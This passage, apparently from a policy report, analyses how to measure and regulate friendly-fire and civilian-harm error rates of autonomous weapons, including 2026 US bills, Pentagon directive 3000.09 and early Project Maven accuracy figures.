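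Soldiers on the ground face the same problem at close range. In 1999 Major Bill McKean, an Army officer in charge of testing identification equipment, told the military news service DVIDS (*Fixes Touted to Combat Friendly Fire Casualties*) that a soldier who waits until he is close enough to be sure has lost his advantage.

Better evidence can reduce one kind of error without increasing the other, because it makes friends and threats easier to tell apart instead of just moving the threshold. In a small experiment, *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* varied how well participants with rifles could see and how reliable their identification aid was. Both significantly affected how many friendly targets they engaged, but neither significantly affected how many threats they missed. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have failed to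 detect a modest effect on missed threats. Still, it suggests that developers should not assume every reduction in friendly fire has to cause deaths elsewhere.

### How sure a weapon should be before it fires

The best threshold depends on the harm each error would do. Let W be the expected number of deaths from wrongly firing, H the expected number from wrongly holding fire, and p the probability that the object is an enemy. If correct decisions cost nothing, firing causes fewer expected deaths when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × W. Rearranged, the weapon should fire only if:

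p > W ÷ (W + H)

The probability p already includes the base rate. Multiplying W ÷ H by the number of friends per enemy gives the required strength of the sensor evidence itself, which is how many times more likely an enemy must be than a friend to produce that evidence.

These invented figures apply the rule to a ship and to a patrol in a town. An attacker that gets through the ship's defenses has a 50 percent chance of killing 100 sailors, while firing on a jet by mistake kills its crew of two. The patrol sees a person holding what may be a rifle. The patrol members are behind cover and can look again, so if the person is an enemy, holding fire carries only a 10 percent chance that one member dies.

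| | Ship | Patrol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected deaths from wrongly firing (W) | 2 | 1 |
| Expected deaths from wrongly holding fire (H) | 50 | 0.1 |
| Minimum probability of an enemy | 4% | 91% |
| Friends or civilians per enemy | 20 | 100 |
| How many times likelier the evidence must be from an enemy | 0.8 | 1,000 |

The ship should fire even when the evidence slightly favors a friend, which is why carrier crews treat an unknown aircraft as hostile. The patrol needs very strong evidence that a target is an enemy before it fires. But the ship's rule holds only while friends are fairly scarce. It makes sense when all of a carrier's own jets are aboard, but it can be disastrous while they are returning. With 4,000 friends per enemy, the ship should fire only if the evidence is at least 160 times more likely to come from an enemy than from a friend.

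Other defenses raise how sure the ship should be before it fires. If another battery has a 90 percent chance of stopping whatever the ship lets through, H falls from 50 to 5, and the ship should wait to fire until it is at least 29 percent sure.

People may also misjudge H. The tank that shoots first has a large advantage, according to *Avoiding Fratricide*, so crews tend to treat an unknown vehicle as hostile. Yet many friendly-fire incidents in the Gulf War happened at night, at ranges where the Iraqis lacked the sensors to shoot back, so the crews could have waited longer at less risk than they probably believed. An unmanned vehicle has more reason to wait, because it has no crew to lose. A machine that copied a good human gunner's threshold would therefore often fire too soon, unless it was protecting people nearby.

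So far, W and H count every friendly death equally. Army Technology defends this on the grounds that "dead is dead regardless of which bullets do the killing". But friendly fire also lowers morale and trust, causes excessive caution, strains coalitions and has political repercussions, according to *Representing the Human Decision Maker in Combat Identification*. The Office of Technology Assessment considered how to weigh friendly-fire deaths against deaths from enemy fire a difficult policy question. Some extra weight on friendly-fire deaths seems justified, but a large one is hard to defend, because a commander who counted each of them ten times would accept up to ten deaths from enemy fire to prevent one.

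This makes the threshold a decision for commanders and governments, not just engineers. *Removable Defects* (2026), a paper on when an automated system should act and when it should refer a case to someone else, calls such a threshold "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant". Its rule, which dates from work by C. K. Chow in the 1950s, compares the waste from a needless referral with the harm from failing to make a necessary one. A weapon watching a road might lose only seconds by asking a person to look, while one facing a ballistic missile might lose its only chance to fire. A sensible design could therefore refer doubtful cases to a person when watching the road but decide them itself when facing the missile.

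### Why a low friendly-fire rate does not protect civilians

Much of the technology for preventing friendly fire protects only the people who carry it. *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2009) compares IFF with blue-force tracking, which reports where friendly units are. Civilians on the ground have neither, and an army could hardly give them transponders without enemy fighters getting some too.

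In a hypothetical town with 50 friendly soldiers, 20 enemy fighters and 5,000 civilians, a weapon fires on anyone who appears to be armed and has no friendly beacon. All the beacons work, so its friendly-fire rate is zero. But if it wrongly classifies 1 percent of the civilians as armed because they are carrying tools or sticks, it will fire on 50 of them. Even if it also finds all 20 fighters, 71 percent of the people it fires on will be civilians.

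The American experience in Afghanistan was similar. CNA (2018) found that friendly fire was easier to solve than civilian casualties, partly because friendly forces could share information about themselves. Friendly fire became less of a concern fairly early in the war, while civilian casualties remained a serious problem for years. Misidentification led to about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused. In Kunar province in May 2011, soldiers at an outpost that had been attacked every day for a week saw four people moving rocks on a nearby ridge. One seemed to have a weapon slung across the back, and none wore the headscarves that local women usually wear. The soldiers attacked, killing one girl and wounding four others. The girls had been cutting grass with metal sickles and had used their headscarves to carry the grass.

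A friendly-force tracker would not have prevented that attack. In Afghanistan, it helped to learn what normal civilian activity looked like in an area and to plan operations so that troops had fewer decisions to make under pressure. CNA reports that civilian casualties fell with no apparent increase in friendly casualties or loss of effectiveness. As in the rifle experiment, better information made the trade-off less severe.

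A weapon's technical qualities can also be a poor guide to how many civilians it will harm. Drones carry high-resolution cameras and precise weapons, yet a study cited by CNA found that they caused civilian-casualty incidents in Afghanistan at ten times the rate of crewed aircraft. CNA blames how forces used them, including complicated chains of command and poor information sharing, and cautions that the finding is specific to that time and place.

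The outcome table also leaves out harm to bystanders. A missile that hits an enemy commander counts as correct fire even if it also kills the family next door, so civilian harm needs its own measure. CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* analyzed more than 2,000 incidents of civilian harm and identified 12 pathways that led to it.

How well friendly-fire rates predict civilian harm depends on how the weapon identifies its targets. A weapon that requires positive evidence of hostility, such as an enemy radar signal, protects both friendly forces and civilians. If it mainly checks for proof that something is friendly, it protects only those who can supply that proof. Testers could find out which kind they have by switching off the transponders and trackers of some friendly units. If the false-alarm rate jumps, the weapon has been relying on equipment that civilians lack.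 The test is imperfect because soldiers carry weapons and look more like enemy fighters than most civilians do.

Which mistakes to count also depends on where the weapon is used. CNA points out that civilians are rare underwater and easier to distinguish from military targets in air defense, where friendly fire remains a risk. Friendly fire is a reasonable main measure for a weapon that only attacks submarines. Air defense also needs a measure of civilian harm, as the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 showed. In a town, civilian harm should usually be the main measure.

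### What each measure rewards

Any measure that affects a weapon's approval will also influence how developers build it and how units use it. The table applies four candidate measures to Patriot in 2003.

| Measure | Patriot's result | What it rewards | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False engagements per engagement | 2 of 11, or 18% | Firing only on strong evidence | Changes with the number of enemies |
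| False engagements per friendly encounter | About 1 in 20,500 flights | Recognizing friends | A weapon that never fires gets a perfect score |
| False engagements per operating hour | About 1 in 21,600 | Avoiding both mistakes and breakdowns | Improves if the weapon sits where there are no friends |
| Net friendly lives | 3 lost, unknown number saved | Stopping threats while sparing friends | Requires a guess about what the enemy would have done |

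Commanders naturally want to know how likely a shot is to be wrong. The rate per engagement measures this, but it can mislead about the total damage. In records from the National Training Center, attacking units had about three times the friendly-fire rate of defending units, but defenders shot so much more that they caused almost as many friendly casualties. *Introduction and Historical Perspective* illustrates this with 15 percent of 100 hits and 5 percent of 300 hits, which both come to 15.

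The rate per friendly encounter is the best basis for an identification standard. It does not change when the enemy fires more missiles, and testers can deliberately set up encounters with friendly vehicles or aircraft. They should always report it with the miss rate from the same tests at the same threshold. Otherwise, a developer could pass the friendly-fire test with one setting and the threat test with another. A force can then use Bayes' rule to estimate what share of its attacks would wrongly target friends, given the mix of friends and enemies it expects.

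But some accidents do not start with a friendly encounter. In Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown, for example, Patriot fired at a false track. Testers who only flew friendly jets past the radar might never have found the fault. An hourly rate would count such accidents, along with those caused by guns that lock onto chaff or break down while firing. Testers should therefore also run the weapon for long periods with nothing to shoot at, in the conditions where they expect it to be used.

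Net friendly lives is the number of deaths a weapon prevents by stopping the enemy minus the number it causes by friendly fire. It comes closest to measuring what a force wants for its own troops, which is for as many as possible to survive. Patriot killed three airmen in 2003. If one of the nine missiles it stopped would otherwise have killed 28 people, as the Dhahran Scud did, it saved 25 lives on balance. If all nine would have landed in empty desert, the net result was three deaths. Nobody can observe what the missiles would have hit, and whoever wants the weapon approved has an incentive to assume the worst. The measure also leaves out civilians, so a weapon could improve its score by firing at everyone in a town who might be an enemy.

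Even if a weapon saves more people than it kills by mistake, the friendly deaths may still have been avoidable. The weapon should be compared with the best available alternative, not with having no weapon at all. If the narrower missile profile that the British inquiry favored would have spared the Tornado and still let Patriot stop all nine ballistic missiles, then the two deaths under the broader profile were unnecessary, however many people Patriot saved overall.

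## Which humans to compare with, and what the rules say

The best available alternative to an autonomous weapon is usually a weapon that people aim or supervise, so anyone setting a reliability standard has to specify which people to compare it with. The clearest attempt in legislation is the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (S. 4113), which US Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced in March 2026. It would ban the Pentagon from using lethal force with autonomous weapons "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision".

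The defense secretary could waive this ban for a particular system for up to a year, and could renew the waiver. Each time, the secretary would have to certify to Congress that extraordinary circumstances require the waiver. The secretary would also have to certify the probability that the system will produce "a result inconsistent with commander intent". That probability could not exceed the "documented error rate" for "trained human operators performing equivalent functions under equivalent conditions".

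This comparison applies only to weapons that need the waiver, so a weapon doesn't have to meet the error-rate test if the Pentagon decides that humans already exercise enough judgment over its use. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" comes from existing Pentagon policy and has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

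The waiver also doesn't fit well with Senator Slotkin's reasons for the ban. *AI Guardrails Act*, a summary from her office, argues that people must keep control of some decisions "regardless of the merits of AI-enabled decision-making". Under the waiver, a machine could make those decisions if it performed well enough.

### The clause, part by part

Measuring errors against the commander's intent works well for most friendly fire, because commanders almost never want to hit their own troops. It works less well when the commander is misinformed. In the 1991 Apache incident, the ground commander had approved the attack that destroyed two American vehicles, so the result matched the order. A lawyer could argue either way about whether the attack was "inconsistent with commander intent".

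Intent is also a weak test for civilian harm. If a commander expects a strike to kill five bystanders and goes ahead, their deaths are not an error under the clause. The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (HALO Act), which Senator Adam Schiff introduced in June, has a better definition for this purpose. Its term "unintended engagement" covers damage to people or objects that operators did not mean to target, including collateral damage beyond what the law of armed conflict, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

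Slotkin's bill is inconsistent about which errors to count. The secretary has to certify only the probability of a result contrary to intent, but the test results sent to Congress must also cover the probability of "misidentifying a target" and of "taking unintended action". A weapon that labels a friendly tank as hostile and then jams has misidentified a target, although the commander may never notice a bad result. It makes sense to count such cases, because another weapon could make the same mistake and fire.

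The "documented" requirement is the hardest to meet, because armed forces seldom record how many times people correctly held fire. Undetected mistakes also make human crews look more reliable than they are. Suppose crews wrongly fire on 5 in every 1,000 friendly vehicles, but investigators discover only one in five of these mistakes. The documented rate is then 1 in 1,000. A machine that errs twice in 1,000 encounters on a fully instrumented test range would fail, even though its error rate is less than half that of the crews. Measuring people and machines with the same instruments is the only way to avoid this problem.

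"Trained" sets a minimum standard for the humans but doesn't define its level. The Patriot crews of 2003 were trained, but badly. A force that cut training would raise its human error rate and so make its machines easier to approve. The yearly renewals could make this worse, because operators lose practice once a machine takes over their job, and each new certification could compare the machine with less skilled people. Congress could prevent this by keeping the human baseline at its level from before the machine took over.

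"Equivalent functions" leaves open how much of the work to compare. An image classifier and a sailor who names aircraft from photographs perform equivalent functions, but the crew of the Gettysburg did not decide to fire by looking at photographs. That decision involved radar operators, the captain, the staff on the carrier and several radio channels. If a machine will replace that whole chain, the fair comparison is with the whole chain, including the chances people in it have to catch a mistake.

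The conditions have to be equivalent too. A careless tester could easily favor the machine, for example by limiting people to ten seconds because the software decides in ten. People should face only the time limits that the enemy imposes. The F-15 pilots over Iraq in 1994 had time for another pass, and a good crew would have used it. People should also be as tired and frightened as they would be in a real fight, which is difficult to arrange in a test.

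The bill has two further weaknesses. The secretary, who wants the weapon, certifies that it is good enough and can wait up to five days after issuing the waiver to notify Congress. The bill also requires every notification to include results from realistic operational tests, even when the waiver allows formal development to begin, and a weapon at that stage can't have such results.

### Three weapons under the clause

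The clause works differently for a missile interceptor that has to fire within seconds, an armed drone searching a street, and a long-range missile that looks for its own target on arrival.

| Part of the clause | Interceptor | Drone in a street | Long-range strike |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Result contrary to intent | A friendly aircraft is hit, or a missile gets through | A friendly soldier or civilian is hit, or a gunman escapes | The missile hits whatever has moved into the area |
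| Documented human rate | Thin, and only for supervised batteries | Mostly from investigations of known incidents | Few strikes, often with nobody on the ground to check |
| Equivalent human function | Supervising an automatic battery | Choosing targets from the drone's video | Planning the strike and confirming the target on arrival |
| Equivalent conditions | Seconds to decide, with many friends in the sky | The same view and the same physical safety | The same delay between the last report and the strike |

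Unaided people are a nearly worthless comparison for an interceptor because they cannot do its job. Imagine that 10 missiles and 1,000 friendly aircraft fly past a battery. A crew aiming by hand stops one missile and fires on no friendly aircraft, making nine errors. An automatic system stops all 10 missiles but fires on five friendly aircraft, making five errors. If missed missiles count as results contrary to intent, the automatic system passes. It may even be the right choice, since the nine missiles the crew missed could kill many people. But friendly pilots are in more danger from the automatic system than from the crew, and the single error rate doesn't show this.

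A better baseline for an interceptor is the crew of an existing battery who supervise its software. Testers should compare the interceptor and the crew on false engagements and missed threats separately.

The standard for an autonomous drone depends heavily on whether it is compared with a soldier on foot or a remote pilot. The pilot is the right comparison because, unlike the soldier, the pilot is in no danger and can circle for another look, as the drone can.

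Jamming complicates the comparison with a remote pilot. One reason to make a drone autonomous is that the enemy can cut its radio link. If the test conditions include a broken link, the remote pilot cannot fire, and so misses every threat but makes no false engagements. No machine can beat a false-engagement rate of zero. Testers would have to compare the jammed machine with a pilot whose link works, or with whatever else the force would use when drones are jammed, such as artillery. The HALO Act avoids the problem by requiring that an unmanned weapon with lost or degraded communications attack only targets that an authorized person has already selected.

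The main difficulty with the long-range missile is the delay. If it takes 40 minutes to arrive, a friendly convoy driving at 30 miles per hour can cover 20 miles. The commander may have been right at launch that the area held only enemy vehicles, but friendly troops could have moved in since. A pilot on the same mission could hear about that by radio. The missile should therefore be compared with a planning staff and a pilot who can still receive warnings, because a staff that picks coordinates and never looks again would also miss the friendly troops' arrival.

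Human error rates for such strikes are also very uncertain. If investigators know of no mistakes in 50 strikes, the true rate could still be almost 6 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The secretary could set the "documented error rate" at zero, which no machine could be shown to match, or use an estimate with a range so wide that nearly any machine would pass.

### Average crews, best crews and past wars

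An average can be a poor standard when a few people make most of the mistakes. If ten crews each judged 1,000 friendly aircraft, and eight crews wrongly fired on 2 each, one on 10 and one on 24, they would make 50 mistakes in all, an average of 5 per crew. A machine that made 4 mistakes per 1,000 would be better than the average but worse than eight of the ten crews.

Replacing all ten crews with the machine would reduce the total from 50 mistakes to 40. Retraining the two weakest crews to the level of the others would reduce it to 20. The machine would pass a standard based on the average without anyone considering retraining, which is cheaper and works better. The machine might still be useful in some places, since replacing only the worst crew with it would reduce mistakes from 50 to 30.

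Requiring the machine to match the best crew would avoid this problem, but the best record depends partly on luck. The eight good crews are equally skilled, and each is expected to make 2 mistakes in 1,000 encounters. There is still about a two-in-three chance that at least one of them makes none, which would set the standard at zero. The typical well-trained crew, here with 2 expected mistakes, is a more stable standard than either the average or the best performer.

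The historical record is useful for checking whether a proposed standard is absurdly strict or lax, but it is a poor standard in itself. It mixes different jobs, and it does not change when people improve. If better data links halve crews' mistakes, replacing them with a machine that only matches crews from 2003 could make friendly fire more common.

### The same sensors, or the same job

Giving a person the same sensor data as the machine shows which of them interprets it better. This helps engineers separate bad judgment from bad data, but it leaves out much of what makes real crews safer. The Gettysburg's crew, for example, had a radio, and someone used it to tell them to stop shooting. A machine might make fewer mistakes than a sailor who has only the radar data, but more than a ship's crew with radios and colleagues.

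Nathan Wood, in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, argues for comparing people using conventional weapons with people using autonomous ones, rather than people with machines, because soldiers always use weapons of some kind. In his view, reliability depends on the task and the user, and a new weapon should be judged by how it changes a unit's ability to carry out its mission successfully and responsibly.

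Wood is right that this comparison is closer to the choice a force faces. It includes mistakes by the people who set the weapon up, such as a planner who enters the wrong search area. But the result depends on which conventional weapon is used in the comparison. An autonomous missile might cause less friendly fire than unguided artillery but more than a guided missile with a human operator. If the force could buy either missile, causing less friendly fire than artillery does little to justify choosing the autonomous one.

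The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, also has a baseline of this kind. It would require human oversight of autonomous weapons. The *RAIDA One Pager* (2026) from Coons's office says this includes a manual override until AI systems reach "a reliability threshold comparable to manned systems". A manned system is a crew together with its equipment, so the comparison is fairer than one with a person alone. But "comparable" is looser than Slotkin's "does not exceed", and a developer could argue that a machine with slightly more errors still qualifies.

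The summary also implies that a weapon could lose its override once it reaches the threshold. Removing the override would be a mistake if it still prevented some deaths. A machine as reliable as a crew can fail in different cases, and a person who can stop it may catch some of those failures.

This is why a person aided by AI is the most important comparison when a force is deciding whether to remove the person. The machine in the earlier example makes 4 mistakes per 1,000 friendly aircraft, and an average operator working alone makes 5. If that operator has to approve every shot the machine proposes, and the two err independently, both will be wrong about only 0.02 aircraft per 1,000. If the operator instead trusts the screen and approves 95 percent of the machine's mistakes, 3.8 per 1,000 will remain.

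The supervisor is worth keeping in the first case and makes little difference in the second. But if the machine and the supervisor each detect 90 percent of enemies independently, and both must agree before firing, they will fire on only 81 percent. Only a comparison of the machine alone with the supervised machine that counts both kinds of error can show whether removing the person would help.

### Rules that require a process

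Slotkin's clause is unusual because most rules on autonomous weapons specify who must review the weapons and what tests they must undergo, but not how often they are allowed to be wrong.

The main American policy is Pentagon directive 3000.09, last rewritten in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but human-supervised weapons that defend ships or bases against sudden attacks don't need this review. Testers must show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and designers must minimize the probability and consequences of failures.

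The directive sets no maximum error rate, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need without comparing the weapon with people. DefenseScoop (2024) reported, before the 2025 defense bill passed, that it called for reports to Congress through 2029 on which lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon had approved, rejected or excused from review. Such reports help Congress see when the Pentagon makes exceptions, but listing a weapon as approved does not show how often it errs.

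In June 2026 President Trump ordered an updated version of the directive within 90 days, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Slotkin's bill refers to the version of January 25, 2023, so a looser replacement would not automatically loosen her bill.

Senator Mark Kelly, a former Navy combat pilot, introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (S. 4682) in June. It would require the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation to certify any weapon that could select and engage targets without human supervision before the Pentagon fielded it. This is a stronger check than Slotkin's, because the director's job is to test weapons, not to fight wars with them. An independent team would also try to jam or deceive the weapon, and it would have to be tested again after any significant change to its software or operating environment.

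To be certified, a weapon would have to meet the Pentagon's own "reliability standards", which the bill does not specify. The director would have 18 months to publish testing standards for the AI components, including benchmarks for reliability and for how well people and machines work together. Those benchmarks could set a definite level of reliability for weapons to meet. But the certification requirement has no 18-month delay, so the director might have to certify weapons for more than a year before the testing standards exist.

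The HALO Act has longer lists of reviews and tests, including tests with realistic civilian activity. It would require weapons to be "sufficiently robust to minimize failures", but that phrase gives testers no threshold for rejecting a weapon. Its most concrete performance requirement applies to supervised defensive weapons, which normally skip the advance review. If such a weapon's engagement zone includes a densely populated area, reviewers must certify that it can "effectively distinguish" military targets from civilians and civilian objects, which could mean doing so 90 percent of the time or 99.99 percent.

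Kelly's bill would not prohibit fast interceptors if human supervision remains part of the design. Schiff's HALO Act lifts most of its requirements, though not testing, for weapons used only against incoming munitions when people have no time to approve each shot. That exception applies only if death or serious injury is not reasonably foreseeable. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 made the death of a friendly aircrew foreseeable, so an interceptor working in shared airspace might not qualify.

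Other legislators would rely on political approval or a permanent human role. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* would generally prohibit the deployment of autonomous weapons, with exceptions such as missile defense. The Pentagon could ask Congress to approve other exceptions by joint resolution, valid for three years. Congress could demand error rates before voting, but the bill would not require it to.

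Representatives Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs introduced a bill in July to require human judgment in decisions to use lethal force. In the announcement from Jacobs's office, *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Jacobs lists friendly fire among the dangers of AI mistakes. Beyer, however, objects that no machine should ever decide on its own to kill a person, and on that view a weapon that did so would be unacceptable even if its friendly-fire rate were lower than that of humans.

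### Where the rules stand

The annual defense bill is the most likely way for any of this to become law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft for fiscal year 2027 on June 10. According to the Arms Control Association, the section on autonomous weapons largely follows the Coons-Reed bill and includes substantial parts of Kelly's. The section would write the directive's review process into law, require ways for people to intervene, and create a repository of incidents and near misses. The association does not mention a maximum error rate in its account.

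The House passed its own version on July 22 by 219 votes to 206, MeriTalk reports. It includes a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. But it lacks the Senate draft's requirements for human oversight, according to Giovanni Rocco's *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, published by an advocacy group that supports those requirements. A Senate vote to open debate had failed on July 14 for reasons unrelated to autonomous weapons. The full Senate had apparently still not passed a version by October 15, when Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, compared the House-passed bill with the Senate committee's draft.

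| Rule or bill | Main requirement | Human error rate | Last recorded stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Directive 3000.09 | Senior review and realistic testing | None | 2023 policy; update ordered in June 2026 |
| Slotkin's bill, S. 4113 | Human judgment, or a waiver | Yes, for the waiver | Sent to committee in March |
| Coons-Reed bill | Human oversight, review and testing | "Comparable to manned systems", for the override | Much of it in the Senate's draft defense bill |
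| Kelly's bill, S. 4682 | Certification by the test director | None | Sent to committee in June; parts in the Senate's draft |
| HALO Act, S. 4697 | Senior review and realistic testing | None | Sent to committee in June |
| Senate defense bill, S. 4784 | Review, testing and an incident repository | None reported | Committee draft; vote to open debate failed in July |

The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then lapses. Its sponsors could reintroduce it, but they would have to start again.

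Britain's 2022 policy on military AI requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A 2024 Ministry of Defence rulebook, JSP 936, adds risk assessments and officials with named responsibilities for AI. Neither document sets a maximum friendly-fire rate or uses the performance of British crews as the standard.

The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Governments gave an expert group until the treaty's 2026 review conference to work out the elements of a possible agreement. The group's drafts through 2025 called for human judgment and control suited to the context, with limits on a weapon's targets, area and duration of use. They contained no numerical error rate. Governments would find it hard to agree on one because the group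 works by consensus and they would have to reveal test results they normally keep secret. The talks focus on the law of armed conflict, so friendly fire is largely outside their scope.

### Why a process is not enough

There are good reasons not to write a single maximum false-engagement rate into law. The tolerable rate depends on how many friendly forces a weapon encounters. Legislators also cannot predict every weapon, and a limit that suits today's sensors might soon be too lenient as sensors improve.

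But if a rule requires a process without setting a numerical threshold, officials are free to ignore any fault they find. The Army kept Patriot in service although its own tests had revealed the misclassified tracks. Most of these rules would have required similar tests. Only Slotkin's has a clear point at which a bad result must stop the weapon, and it applies only to waivers.

A law could instead require the Pentagon's test director to set and publish a maximum error rate for each weapon and each kind of use before testing begins. Kelly's benchmarks come close to this. The director would need enough staff to do the work, but the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the director's funding by two-thirds.

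The proposed incident repositories would supply data on machines but not the matching data on people. Under Kelly's bill, a repository would record cases in which an autonomous weapon selected a target contrary to the commander's intent, even if it never fired, which is far better than counting casualties. But it would cover only autonomous weapons and AI. A gunner who aimed at a friendly tank and then held fire would still leave no record, so the Pentagon could still have little idea how often people make the same mistakes.

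Another part of Kelly's bill could help fill this gap by requiring regular assessments of how well operators identify targets by hand, so that they can take over when the automation fails. If assessors gave people and machines the same encounters and recorded every decision, including decisions to hold fire, they would have the documented human error rate that Slotkin's clause needs.

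## What is known about AI accuracy in identifying targets

Few public results compare people and AI on the same targets. The most widely quoted comes from early tests of Maven, the US military's main AI targeting system, in which soldiers correctly identified 84 percent of tanks and the software about 60 percent. That result is now old, and the tests measured only whether a tank was recognized, not whether soldiers or software could tell whose it was. The 2026 war with Iran has produced some well-documented mistakes, but no error rates.

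To estimate how often an AI system would cause friendly fire, testers would need to know how often it labels a friendly object as hostile and how often that label leads to a shot. The evidence below provides neither number.

### The early Maven tests

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video automatically. That December, the team sent its first algorithm to the Middle East to analyze footage from ScanEagle reconnaissance drones. A week into combat trials, the algorithm could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*.

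The program later produced the Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, radar and other data and suggests targets. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps was an early user. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a summer 2020 exercise at Fort Liberty, North Carolina. The software scanned satellite images and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers confirmed the choice, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

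The tank figures come from Bloomberg, whose reporter Katrina Manson has covered Maven for years. According to a summary by the news site Nordot, Bloomberg's comparison covered "various types of imaging data".

| Task | People | Maven |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People, vehicles and buildings in drone video, December 2017 | No figure | About 80% |
| Tanks in several kinds of imagery, early tests | 84% | About 60% |
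| Tanks in snow, early tests | No figure | About 30% |

The first and second rows cover different tasks, so Maven did not necessarily get worse between them. Comparing the software's 30 percent in snow with the soldiers' 84 percent is also unfair, because snow probably makes tanks harder for people to see too. A fair comparison would test soldiers on the same snowy images.

The strength of the result depends on how many tanks were in the test. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) repeats the percentages but doesn't give that number. If the soldiers and the software were each tested on 25 tanks, the soldiers got 21 right and the software got 15. Chance alone could produce that gap in percentages with 25 tanks each, but not with 1,000.

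Palantir, a data analysis company, developed most of Maven, but the system also includes technology from Amazon, Microsoft, L3Harris and several others, according to *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*. One image-recognition model in Maven could have a very different score from another.

Most importantly, image recognition has improved a great deal since these tests, so 60 percent is a poor estimate of what current software can do. But the Army was using AI in live-fire exercises when, according to the published figures, the software was clearly worse than soldiers at a basic recognition task.

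### Recognizing a tank and knowing whose it is

The tank figures probably mean that, of every 100 tanks in the images, soldiers recognized 84 and Maven about 60. If so, they are detection rates and do not include cases where soldiers or Maven mistook something else for a tank.

Accounting for this omission could reverse the ranking, because software that misses more tanks may also mistake far fewer other vehicles for tanks. Suppose a set of images shows 100 tanks and 10,000 other vehicles. Soldiers find 84 of the tanks but mistake 1 percent of the other vehicles for tanks, so 100 of the 184 entries on their target list are wrong. The software finds only 60 tanks but mistakes just 0.1 percent of the other vehicles, so 10 of its 70 entries are wrong.

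Even a program that made neither mistake could cause friendly fire, because the label "tank" does not show whose tank it is. Ukraine and Russia, for example, both use Soviet-designed tanks.

An American raid in Syria shows how large the gap between detecting a target and identifying it can be. In October 2019, US special forces attacked the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the village of Barisha. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, reports that Maven detected a nearby vehicle that American personnel had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor named Barakat said the three men inside were farm laborers driving home from work. His two friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

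If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, which would count as a success in a test that scored only detection. People then decided that the vehicle was a threat, and the software may have influenced them just by pointing it out.

Shabibi also looked at Somalia, where US forces began using Maven in December 2017, and found no evidence that Maven reduced harm to civilians. This gives some reason to doubt claims that AI has already made targeting more accurate, but it is weak evidence that AI caused more deaths. The number of strikes that used Maven is still classified, and civilian deaths can also rise because a force strikes more often or under looser rules.

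Single incidents can also dominate such a comparison, particularly for friendly fire. One US strike in Somalia in September 2016, more than a year before Maven arrived, killed up to 22 members of friendly forces. A before-and-after count could make Maven look like a great improvement if it included that strike, but not if it started a month later.

### People and software working together

In the Fort Liberty exercise, the software proposed a target and people confirmed it, so neither the 84 percent nor the 60 percent describes how well the two performed together. Calculating the combined rate from the separate ones would require knowing how the team combines its answers and whether people and software miss the same tanks.

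If the team accepts a target when either the soldiers or the software recognize it, the team finds at least 84 percent of the tanks, the share the soldiers find without the software. It finds all of them if the software recognizes every tank the soldiers miss. If both must agree, the team finds between 44 and 60 percent of the tanks, depending on how many the soldiers and the software both recognize.

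| Rule | Fewest tanks found | If misses are independent | Most tanks found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Either one is enough | 84% | 94% | 100% |
| Both must agree | 44% | 50% | 60% |

Requiring agreement also screens out more false alarms, so a force worried about friendly fire might prefer it despite the missed enemies.

The order of work also matters. Soldiers who review only what the software proposes have no chance to catch a tank that it misses, even though they are better at spotting tanks. They can find it if they search the images themselves first, but this takes up much of the time that the software was supposed to save.

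These calculations assume that people judge as carefully with the software as without it, which is doubtful. Defense One (2026) describes research at the Wharton business school in which people using AI chatbots relied on the chatbots' answers even when they knew the answers were wrong. The participants were not identifying targets, so the research suggests a risk for soldiers but does not measure it.

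The small rifle experiment that varied the reliability of an identification aid is more relevant, because its participants had to tell friendly targets from enemy ones. But the rate at which participants shoot friendly targets in an experiment also depends on how many friendly targets the experimenters present and on what happens to a participant who waits, so it cannot be applied directly to a battlefield.

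### Hit rates and AI-guided drones in Ukraine

Evidence from Ukraine is easy to misread because a successful drone attack requires both choosing the right target and hitting it. In a common type of semi-autonomous attack, a pilot picks a vehicle on the video screen and software steers the drone during the last part of the flight, when jamming may cut the radio link. Because the pilot has already identified the target, the hit rate for these drones measures how well the software steers.

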